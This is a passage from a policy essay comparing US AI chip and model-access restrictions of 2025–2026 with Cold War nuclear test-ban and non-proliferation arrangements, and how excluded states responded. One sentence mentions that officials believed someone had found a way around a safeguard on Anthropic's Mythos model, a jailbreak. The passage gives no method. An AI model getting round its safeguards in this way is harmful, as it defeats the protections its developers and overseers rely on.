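The rule divided the world into three tiers. Buyers in 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could import advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Every other country was in the middle tier and could import roughly 50,000 chips in total from 2025 to 2027. A middle-tier government could double its country's cap by reaching a security agreement with Washington, and companies that met American security conditions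 could apply for separate, larger allowances.

The tiers split the European Union. Ten members were in the top tier, but the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, were in the middle tier, along with India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. The European Commission objected the same day, but it lobbied rather than threatening retaliation. Two commissioners said that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy chips without limits.

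The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would have hurt American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Objections from the excluded states were only part of the pressure on Washington, because Nvidia had also campaigned hard against the rule. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) listed India, Singapore and Malaysia among the countries that would gain from a change to the rule. It also argued that Washington was asking countries to choose urgently between American and Chinese technology, though many of them had balanced between great powers for decades.

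The caps never took effect, so there is no evidence of how middle-tier states would have behaved under them. A middle-tier government could see that signing a security agreement would improve its position. The rule was therefore a weak sign of hostility towards those states, judged by whether compliance would earn admission.

### The model cut-off of June 2026

In early June 2026, Anthropic said it would extend access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On 12 June the Commerce Department ended that access by ordering the company to suspend all use by foreign nationals of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited public version. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

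Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government's letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had found a way around a safeguard, which fits the jailbreak that American Action Forum mentions.

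The Diffusion Rule had ranked countries by how much Washington trusted them, but this order applied equally to a British ministry and a Chinese laboratory. It was therefore poor evidence that Washington was hostile to its allies, but much better evidence that they could lose a tool overnight, without warning or a detailed explanation.

The government had lifted the order by early September. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), by three researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the administration also seemed to press OpenAI into limiting access to its newest model, then dropped that restriction too. The paper concludes that many countries can use the best models only as long as Washington allows it.

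G7 leaders met at Évian three days after the cut-off. The AI Track's *G7 AI Talks Put U.S. Model Access and China in Focus* reports that they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which selected countries or companies could use advanced American models. It also says the European Commission was assessing the effects of the order, while Europe and Canada pushed harder for technology of their own. The site drafts its articles with generative AI, so its account needs some caution. If it is right, the allies responded to a ban on all foreigners by discussing a return to graded access, presumably expecting to be in the top grade. Such a scheme would help them but leave most other countries without access, as the June order had.

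### Pax Silica's claim not to isolate anyone

The Hudson Institute (2026) lists seven founders of Pax Silica, who signed its declaration on 12 December 2025: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next. The EU, Canada and Taiwan had only guest status at first, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that ten more countries joined in one week of June 2026. The EU joined at the end of that month, after France initially opposed it.

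The State Department said in a fact sheet, quoted by Asia Times, that Pax Silica "is not about isolating others". It described the aim as reducing "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use it to pressure their customers. The Asia Society thinks this heavily implies China. That is a reasonable inference, since China had restricted rare earth exports twice in 2025.

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is about protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. The signatories were the seven founders, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan did not sign. This may mean little, because the State Department had called the meeting a "Founders Retreat" and may not have asked them to.

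The text, most of which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits the signatories to cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure such as ports and power systems. They also agreed to set up working groups, and American officials have proposed five, on subjects ranging from supply chains to AI security. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what these groups could deliver within six months.

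The declaration does not name China. According to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), it defines sensitive technologies partly by what "hostile actors" could gain from them, including undue economic leverage over the signatories. It also calls for action against "non-market policies and practices", American officials' usual phrase for Chinese subsidies and state-owned companies. A rule against stealing chip designs would apply to anyone who stole them, but few countries other than China have enough industry for their subsidies to worry all ten signatories. Washington issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres the same day as the declaration.

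Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the next day that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological dividing lines and exclusive groups, VOA reports. This was milder than the ministry's response to the data-centre rule a day later. The declaration did not immediately deprive China of anything, and Xi was about to host Trump in Shenzhen.

Signatories can describe the same agreement quite differently. Israel's announcement, reported in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, presents the agreement as "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries keep control of their technology through alliances rather than on their own.

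### Telling partners to choose

*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, an August 2026 Reuters report carried by the Indian Express, describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI cooperation in June. The signatories were Pax Silica's members and some others. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warned that signing Pax Silica was a commitment incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

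The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't establish when the department would send it or whether it would change first. The department refused to comment. By October, however, it was saying much the same in public. According to Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs* (2026), an Associated Press report, the department said that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision.

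This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the coalition isolates nobody. A ban on reselling American chips to China would protect a supply chain. WAICO, China's AI cooperation organisation, deals mainly with training, standards and governance, and joining it doesn't give China any minerals or chips. Washington could plausibly fear that shared standards will eventually draw a member's industry towards Chinese suppliers. But a condition on membership itself, not just on what a member sells, works as a test of loyalty. Beijing now has better evidence for its charge of exclusive groups than the declaration's wording provided.

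### Kazakhstan in both coalitions

On 25 June 2026, Kazakhstan became the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica. Its government hoped for investment, technology transfer, AI infrastructure and high-tech manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Three weeks later, its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, was in Shanghai for the signing that made Kazakhstan a founding member of WAICO, where it hopes to help set AI standards.

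Kazakhstan has a lot to lose if it alienates either the United States or China. In 2026 it signed a deal involving Nvidia to invest up to $10 billion in a "data centre valley". Local officials put Chinese direct investment at a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Kazakhstan's critical minerals and cheap electricity attract both countries. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging" but that her country was in a "very precarious spot".

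An example with illustrative numbers shows why such a state might ignore a warning. Suppose its ties with the American coalition are worth 10 and its ties with the Chinese one are worth 3. If it leaves the Chinese coalition, it keeps 10. If it stays in both, it keeps 13 unless Washington expels it, which would leave it with 3. If the probability of expulsion is p, staying in both is worth 13 − 10p on average, which is more than 10 when p is below 0.3. If Beijing would also punish it for leaving by withholding investment worth 4, leaving is worth only 6, and staying in both is better when p is below 0.7.

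This assumes that Washington would expel the state without a final chance to choose. If the state expects an ultimatum first, it loses almost nothing by staying in both coalitions until one arrives and then leaving the Chinese one. An unsent draft gives it little reason to leave sooner. It may still lose out before then, because American companies might hesitate to build data centres in a country whose standing is uncertain.

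In late October Kazakhstan was still in both. Its embassy in Washington had not responded when Reuters asked about the draft letter.

### India inside one coalition

The Diffusion Rule would have capped India's chip imports, and India was not a founder of Pax Silica. India joined it in February 2026, and in November was one of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration. In less than two years, it had moved from the restricted middle tier to the coalition's inner group. Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates made the same move, so half of the declaration's signatories were countries whose chip imports the Biden administration had planned to cap. Their signing suggests that the planned caps did not leave deep resentment, but the caps were withdrawn before they could do any harm.

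India has looked for influence through the United Nations rather than hedging as Kazakhstan has. It wasn't on the lists of WAICO signatories in July, and it probably has little interest in joining a body based in Shanghai while it competes with China and disputes a border with it.

The suspension of Mythos and Fable in June 2026 applied to Indian citizens even though their government had joined Pax Silica four months earlier. It also applied to citizens of Japan and Britain, both founding members. Membership in the supply-chain coalition evidently didn't include any right to American models. India continued to fund domestic computing power through its IndiaAI Mission, although Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive".

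### What the affected states did

| Response | Example | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbied | The European Commission asked for chip sales without limits in January 2025 | Washington withdrew the caps in May, partly for other reasons |
| Joined | India and the EU signed Pax Silica in 2026 | A part in joint projects, but no guaranteed access to models |
| Hedged | Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO | Investment from both sides, and an American warning |
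| Funded its own AI | The EU, Japan, South Korea and India | More domestic models and computing power, still mostly on American chips |

States hedge in more ways than by joining both coalitions. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, is also considering joining WAICO, according to a fuller version of the Associated Press report in Business Standard. Indonesia has joined WAICO, and an adviser to its government said it "should be able to be part of both". In September the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese company's open model, while Saudi Arabia also had a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Foreign Studies expects even Japan to accept cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

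Using both American and Chinese AI products is harder to punish than joining both countries' organisations, since anyone can download an open model without their government signing an agreement. Hass (2025), a former director for China on the US National Security Council, advises Southeast Asian governments to keep balancing between the American and Chinese technology systems. He admits that this position is uncomfortable, but thinks it would be more dangerous for the region to be seen as exclusively aligned with one power.

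No affected government seems to have retaliated, although several could. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory chips and materials that American AI companies need. But they also rely on the United States for processors, models and, in many cases, defence, so they would probably lose more than they gained by retaliating.

### Sovereign AI as racing or insurance

A "sovereign AI" programme gives a country more control over the AI it uses, for example by paying for domestic models or data centres. If fear of exclusion drove these programmes, governments should have started or enlarged them after a restriction. But most began before the June 2026 cut-off. India approved its mission in March 2024, ten months before the Diffusion Rule. South Korea's public project supports several competing groups of companies, and Korean developers had eight models on a list of notable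 models in 2025. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommended sovereign AI strategies in February 2026, four months before the cut-off.

The European programme is the best test of whether restricted access makes allies spend more on their own AI, because its figures are public. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, sets them out in *Middle power AI agency* (2026). In February 2025, a month after the Diffusion Rule, the EU announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large AI data centres called "gigafactories". The rule's caps may have helped the case for this plan. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the Mythos cut-off, the Commission proposed a law that would let public bodies consider more than price when they buy cloud and AI services. On 30 July, seven weeks after the cut-off, it opened the tender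 for the gigafactories with up to €10 billion of public money, which Brookings notes was a smaller public commitment than in 2025. Losing Mythos had not made European leaders spend more on gigafactories by the end of July.

The sums are also far too small for a race to the frontier. Spending on the gigafactories would total about €30 billion over several years, including the private investment the Commission hopes for, and the first should open around mid-2028. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is building models for robots and factories and plans to finish its robotics model around 2030.

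These programmes look more like insurance, because governments are paying for domestic systems in case they lose access to American ones, even though the domestic systems may be worse. The domestic models would keep working after another order like the one in June, since no American company could switch them off. But Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and Mistral, France's leading AI company, relies on Nvidia's hardware and Microsoft's money. If chip sales were banned, data centres could keep using the chips they had, but they couldn't add more or replace old chips with newer ones.

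Some of the spending is industrial policy rather than racing or insurance. EU members compete to host the data centres and get the jobs, as they would for a car factory. A programme can serve national industry and also be useful if the country is cut off, so its existence is weak evidence of how threatened a government feels.

Racing also includes taking less care, and a coalition can put pressure on its own members to do this. In June 2026, 35 governments signed a statement committing them to favour growth over strict regulation of AI. The statement is symbolic, and a country can regulate lightly and still test its models well. But if any of these states does become less careful, the reason may be that it joined the coalition rather than that other states excluded it.

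### Two strategies for middle powers

Winter-Levy and his co-authors think the best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on how much better the best systems are than cheap or open alternatives, a gap they call the "frontier premium". The combinations of these two factors give four scenarios, named "Chokepoint World", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage".

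In the Chokepoint World scenario, progress is fast and the gap is large. This assumes that computing power continues to bring big gains, that American companies stop rivals from copying their models' abilities, and that export controls preserve the American lead in chips. Washington then has the means and the motive to keep the best systems for itself. The researchers advise other countries to control something that American AI companies can't do without, so that a cut-off would hurt the United States too. They consider such leverage useful in almost every scenario. They also admit that the speed of progress and the size of the gap aren't independent, and that the world may move from one scenario to another.

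Leverage has had mixed results. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make things the chip industry can't easily replace, were all in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule. But their citizens lost access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026 like everyone else. Leverage may work better against a rule that officials spend months drafting than against an emergency order.

Brookings recommends what it calls modular sovereignty. Middle powers would share the expensive parts of AI, such as large training runs and computing power, rather than try to match the United States or China. Each would control how it uses the results. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, so committing even a small share of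 that in advance would give suppliers a reason to invest.

The plan needs several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. It also assumes that American and Chinese suppliers won't have taken these markets before the new systems are ready, and that governments will commit to buying from one another. Those governments have struggled to agree on where to put a data centre. Brookings acknowledges most of these difficulties. Unlike the Carnegie researchers, it warns against using Europe's lithography machines or Korea's memory chips as leverage, because this would invite the confrontation that middle powers need to avoid.

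Washington might still oppose a joint project between Europe, Japan and South Korea. Brookings expects it to consider licence conditions on chips, tighter cloud contracts or pressure through security ties. The State Department's draft letter ruled out "duplicative" initiatives without mentioning China, so officials could apply that wording to the joint project too. The three partners would then have to choose between keeping the project as insurance and staying in good standing in a coalition they joined partly for security.

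## What happened when nuclear and missile powers coordinated without others?

The US-China talks and the coalitions around AI are too new for anyone to know how excluded states will respond in the long run. The nuclear agreements of the Cold War also excluded some states, and historians know how those states responded. Archives also hold some of what officials wrote in private, which is better evidence of an arrangement's aim than its published text.

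### The test ban of 1963

On 25 July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in Moscow on the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. The three governments wrote it by themselves, then invited everyone else to sign. According to Time's *The Nonsigners*, the State Department expected more than 100 signatories.

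China attacked the treaty six days later. In the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), Beijing again called it a "big fraud" that tried to preserve the three powers' monopoly and restrict everyone else. It added that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests since signing. The complaint has some force, because a state that has already tested hundreds of bombs gives up much less than a beginner when both stop open-air testing.

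Beijing also made a counter-proposal, summarised in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. All states would destroy their nuclear weapons, close their foreign bases and end every kind of test, and a conference of all heads of government would discuss how to do it. China risked little by proposing this, because no nuclear power was likely to accept it.

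China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, less than fifteen months after the treaty. It can't have started the programme in response, because Foreign Minister Chen Yi had told German reporters in May 1958 that China would make atomic bombs, and by Beijing's account the Soviet Union had stopped helping in June 1959. Beijing's statement on the day of the test gives little reason to think the treaty made China hurry. Beijing mainly blamed American threats, such as submarines with nuclear missiles in the Taiwan Strait, though it also said that China wanted to break the nuclear monopoly, which the treaty had come to represent.

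Private American papers partly support the Chinese view that the treaty was aimed at China. In the *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22* (1963), Under Secretary of State George Ball wrote that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, presumably wanted to keep China and Germany from getting the bomb. Ball thought Khrushchev also hoped to use the treaty to turn opinion in poorer countries against China. He was more guarded about American aims, writing only of what would follow "if" a principal object was to frustrate China's nuclear ambitions. In the *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27* (1963), General Maxwell Taylor, the highest-ranking American officer, asked the State Department how far the treaty would reduce tension, restrain the arms race and "accentuate the split in the Communist Bloc". American officials evidently saw China's isolation as one of several possible benefits,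 so Beijing had better grounds for feeling targeted than for calling the whole treaty a fraud.

### What Washington offered France

France had worked on nuclear weapons since 1955 and tested its first in 1960. Unlike China, it received a US offer to explore "alternatives" that might make its tests in the atmosphere unnecessary. Kennedy made the offer in his *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, where he also asked President Charles de Gaulle to put off his decision.

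The offer was deliberately vague. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records that Kennedy agreed not to make the wording about nuclear help more precise, as his ambassador in Paris had suggested. At the same meeting, the Americans decided to urge the Russians not to comment if de Gaulle refused to sign. Washington planned to ask its main enemy to help it manage an ally, which is roughly what people mean when they accuse two powers of running a condominium.

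De Gaulle refused anyway. Time's *Ring-Around-the-Rockets* quotes him as saying that the agreement was so harmless it "cannot inconvenience anybody", and that it would not divert France from arming itself. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

Ball had opposed the offer, and his reasons help explain why it failed. De Gaulle wanted a force he could use when French and American policy differed, so help with American conditions would defeat its purpose. In a second memorandum, *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle* (Ball, 1963), Ball argued that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions. Ball also feared that West Germany would see France gain a privileged status while West Germany itself gave up nuclear weapons, that China would press Moscow for similar help, and that other allies would conclude that Washington gave in to blackmail.

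Some officials worried that continued French testing would give the Soviet Union an excuse to leave the treaty. Ball thought the Soviets wanted the treaty too much to leave. They stayed in, and the leading states could tolerate two holdouts.

De Gaulle explained the long list of signatories by saying that most had no means of testing, so asking them to sign was like asking someone not to swim across the Channel (Time's *Apres Moi?*). This was true of most signatories, but not of the most important ones. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, by Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, describes a secret American study from early 1963 that named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. All except China joined the test ban, but India, Israel and South Africa later built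 nuclear explosives, which the treaty didn't forbid. A state can sign an agreement and keep its options open, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that outsiders have accepted the leaders' aims.

China later accepted a stricter ban, the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. It took part in the negotiations from beginning to end and was among the first to sign in September 1996, while India voted against the text at the United Nations (Chinese Foreign Ministry). Taking part may have made China more willing to sign, but China had also just finished a series of tests, and India had carried out only one test.

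### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as condominium

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) required much more than the test ban. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear work. The nuclear states promised not to transfer nuclear weapons, to share civilian technology, and to negotiate in good faith about disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline.

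Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state counted as nuclear if it had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China qualified by less than three years, and India could not gain that status with its later test. Because the date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, no state could rush to test a device before the cutoff. An AI agreement that gave privileges to whoever reached some capability by a future date would reward such a rush.

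The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty, and West Germans were among its angriest critics. In February 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained of nuclear complicity between the superpowers. The former chancellor Konrad Adenauer compared the draft to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. They were right that Moscow was targeting West Germany. Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews by historians and political scientists, includes a remark found by the historian Balazs Szalontai, in which a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said "The treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb, by contrast, would cause no serious international tension.

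West Germany nevertheless signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. An excluded state can therefore join an arrangement even when it is right that the arrangement is aimed at it.

### Coe and Vaynman on collusion

Scholars had usually explained the NPT either as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers forced other states to stay weak, or as a grand bargain, in which those states gave up weapons in return for benefits. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that neither the cartel nor the bargain would have worked without the other.

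Most states, in their account, would rather live in a world where nobody new has the bomb than in one where everybody does. They will give it up if they can trust their neighbours to do the same. A few want it regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce those few or the others will lose that trust. The superpowers can manage this only because most states don't need coercing.

Suppose stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is worth 20 units to each of the two superpowers, and coercing one state takes effort equivalent to 4 units. If fifteen states want the bomb and the superpowers must coerce them all, the effort is 60 units, or 30 each, which is more than stopping the spread is worth to them. If twelve of those states would hold back voluntarily as long as somebody stops the other three, the superpowers need to coerce only three, which takes 12 units, or 6 each.

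Besides sharing the burden, the superpowers worked together because each needed to know that the other wouldn't take advantage. If Washington had put pressure on a friendly country while Moscow offered to protect it, Washington could have lost that country's friendship without stopping it from building a bomb.

Coe and Vaynman use the word "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense. They document how Washington and Moscow pressed states to accept the treaty, reacted to suspicious nuclear activity, and withheld help from states that wanted the bomb. They compiled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and report that the data fit their theory.

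Their explanation of why the collusion began is less secure. They think it began because both superpowers had seen allies become harder to control after acquiring nuclear weapons, as France and China did. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in the forum, accepts that there was collusion but doubts this cause. He thinks Moscow was worried about Germany all along, and Washington changed its position once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities too. He also objects that the theory doesn't explain why the superpowers were so lenient towards some states. Moscow avoided criticising India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because West Germany was by then committed to the treaty and partly because a nuclear India could balance China. Washington failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from acquiring nuclear weapons, and then settled for asking them not to test or declare them.

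So the two powers' joint control was real but selective. Two leading states can agree to restrain others in general and still exempt their friends, which gives the states they do restrain another grievance.

### Why most states complied

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its enforcement greatly reduced the spread, although earlier studies had found no such effect. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because the states that joined most readily may have been those that wanted the bomb least.

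The superpowers gave most of the important doubters something in return for signing the treaty. Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes that each superpower protected many non-nuclear states, which could do without a bomb if they were certain of that protection. West Germany and Japan had American guarantees, and the Soviet Union restrained its allies in Eastern Europe. Members also kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, including uranium enrichment plants. Robichaud points out that this lets a state come very close to a weapon without breaking the rules, which probably made the treaty easier to sign.

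A security guarantee wasn't always necessary. Sweden had seriously considered building a bomb and belonged to no alliance, yet it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than guarantees, export controls or the threat of sanctions. That norm drew on what people had learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The promise of disarmament seems to have mattered less. When the Cold War ended, the superpowers still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other, yet few members had left the treaty or cheated.

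The collusion hasn't lasted. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, reported in January 2026 that Russia and China now obstruct nuclear non-proliferation sanctions they once supported. An arrangement that depends on two rivals working together can weaken when their relations worsen, whatever the excluded states think of it.

### India and the denial of technology

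India refused to sign the NPT, and its officials later called the division the treaty created "nuclear apartheid". In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The exporters of nuclear equipment responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at first known as the London Club, to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions.

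India did not visibly race after this. It kept the option of building weapons but did not test again until 1998. Pakistan did hurry, but it was racing India rather than responding to the suppliers. It had begun its programme in 1972, after losing a war to India, and the Indian test gave it another reason.

Controls on computers and rockets are a closer precedent for AI, because both have large civilian markets. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India a powerful Cray supercomputer for a research institute in Bangalore, fearing it would help design weapons. The United States did allow a less powerful Cray for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up a centre to build a supercomputer at home, which produced the PARAM 8000 in 1991.

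Indians often cite PARAM as proof that technology denial backfires. The refusal does seem to have caused the programme, although another Indian laboratory had built a smaller, similar machine in 1986. But PARAM got its speed by linking many ordinary processors, which were British-designed chips called transputers. India had replaced the American machine but still relied on foreign chips. China faces a harder task because the allied controls also cover chips and the equipment for making them.

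In 1987 seven industrial democracies created the Missile Technology Control Regime to limit exports of missile technology. India already had its own satellite launcher and had been running a missile programme since 1983. In 1991 its space agency agreed to buy cryogenic engines from the Soviet Union, along with the technology to make them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, which must stay extremely cold, so they suit satellite launchers much better than missiles that have to stand ready for months. The United States imposed sanctions on the Indian and Russian agencies in 1992, and the next year Russia agreed to supply finished engines without the technology.

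India started developing its own version and first flew it successfully in January 2014. Its military missiles, which used other fuels, advanced in the meantime, so the controls seem to have slowed the civilian launcher much more than the weapons that justified them. India ended up with its own industry, but only after some twenty years, and it might have built one eventually without the sanctions.

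In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with states that don't accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India kept its weapons but agreed to open its civilian plants to inspectors, continue its moratorium on testing, and follow the group's export rules. Nuti argues that American policy changed because the Bush administration considered other priorities more urgent than non-proliferation. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, but China objected to India's application to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

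Decades of exclusion had not made India unwilling to join, much as the planned chip caps did not stop it from signing up to Pax Silica. But the terms were awkward for everyone who had complied. States that gave up the bomb in return for civilian trade saw India get the trade and keep the bomb, and Pakistan asked for similar treatment without success. A supplier group that admits a holdout because it has become useful may encourage others to hold out and become useful too. (The group's later efforts to explain itself to outsiders are a separate matter.)

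### Who raced and who complied?

| State | Before the arrangement | What the leading states offered or withheld | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, test ban | Building a bomb since the 1950s | No known offer | Refused, and tested in 1964 |
| France, test ban | Had tested since 1960 | Offered to explore technical help | Refused, and continued testing |
| West Germany, NPT | Advanced nuclear industry, no bomb of its own | Offered protection and civilian technology | Protested, then signed in 1969 |
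| Sweden, NPT | Had considered a bomb | Offered civilian technology but no guarantee | Signed in 1968 |
| India, NPT and supplier controls | Civilian programme that could also produce plutonium | Withheld nuclear, computer and rocket technology, then reopened nuclear trade in 2008 | Stayed outside, tested in 1974 and 1998, built its own computers and engines |

None of these states is known to have started a weapons programme because others had left it out of an agreement. The states that refused already had programmes they wanted to protect. This weakens the idea that exclusion by itself causes races, but it also means we can't tell from these cases how a state without a programme would respond to an arrangement that offered it nothing. The superpowers usually did offer such states something.

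These cases also don't rule out that exclusion sped up a programme already under way. To settle that for China, historians would need Chinese budgets and planning papers from before and after July 1963, because Beijing's public statements are weak evidence.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A country can give up nuclear weapons with little loss to its economy, but Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is different. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. No government could accept an AI version of the NPT that required it to do without the technology. It might accept a limit on the most dangerous systems, but it would still want the rest. An excluded state therefore has more to lose from AI controls than from nuclear ones, and more reason to get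 around them. India's experience with computers and rocket engines is a better guide to this than its experience with nuclear weapons.

Horowitz and Kahn add that even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This could make outsiders calmer, because a state slightly behind in AI is not defenceless and so has less to lose by staying behind. It could also make them more determined, because every step towards the frontier brings some benefit. They acknowledge that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, but they consider the idea unproven.

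Private companies build most advanced AI. Kennedy could promise to stop American tests in the atmosphere because his own government carried them out. An American president who promised restraint in AI would have to make several companies comply, and outsiders might reasonably doubt that he could. Companies also want customers abroad, which gives excluded states some access to AI that no nuclear power would have sold them to its own technology, at least until a government restricts sales.

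Software is much harder to count or inspect than warheads or uranium. A nuclear explosion in the open air leaves radioactive debris that other countries can detect, so even states outside the 1963 treaty could check whether its members complied. Training an AI model leaves no such trace. Robichaud notes that outsiders can locate large computing clusters but can't easily tell what they are for. Some researchers Hatz reviews propose counting chips instead, as inspectors count nuclear material, and one thinks this could make verification about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control. Others point out that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that publishing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Until there is a working method, third states can't verify that two leading states are restraining themselves as well as others.

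Supplier controls on AI chips are also less likely to last than those on nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get. They think chips don't meet that condition, because people smuggle them, better algorithms reduce the need for them, and Chinese firms may learn to make them. Chipmaking machines come closer to meeting it.

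The superpowers needed a reason to cooperate. In 1946, while it was still the only country with the bomb, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Moscow refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other, which is close to Nuti's explanation. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

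Even if the United States and China agreed, they would struggle to offer third states an equivalent of the nuclear guarantee. American troops in West Germany made the US promise to defend it believable for decades. The nearest AI counterpart would be assured access to the best models, but Washington withdrew that access from its closest allies without warning in June 2026.

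## Does openness about an arrangement change how outsiders respond?

Governments often respond to complaints about a group that excludes other states by publishing more about it. In the 1990s, for example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group published a history of itself and held seminars for countries outside the group. This reassures an excluded state mostly when the members disclose something that a group trying to hold that state back would not.

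### What members can disclose

Transparency can mean openness about an arrangement's text, its purpose, its members' conduct or their AI capabilities. Members can be open about one of these and secretive about the rest.

| What members disclose | AI example | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Pax Silica's members published their declaration | What the members have promised one another |
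| Purpose | Sullivan explained in 2022 why Washington wanted a large lead in chips | What the members say they want |
| Conduct | Members could publish licensing decisions, incident reports or inspection results | Whether the members do what they promised |
| AI capabilities | A government could reveal how good its companies' unreleased models are | How far behind the outsider is |

Disclosing an arrangement's text, purpose and conduct helps an outsider judge whether the arrangement is aimed at it, while disclosing the members' capabilities helps it judge whether racing would be worthwhile. A state could trust the members completely and still speed up after learning that it was only a few months behind them.

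### How much is a reassuring text worth?

In the earlier worked example, an excluded state saw that the rules covered a broad range of civilian goods and estimated a 0.72 probability that the arrangement was hostile. The numbers that follow are also illustrative.

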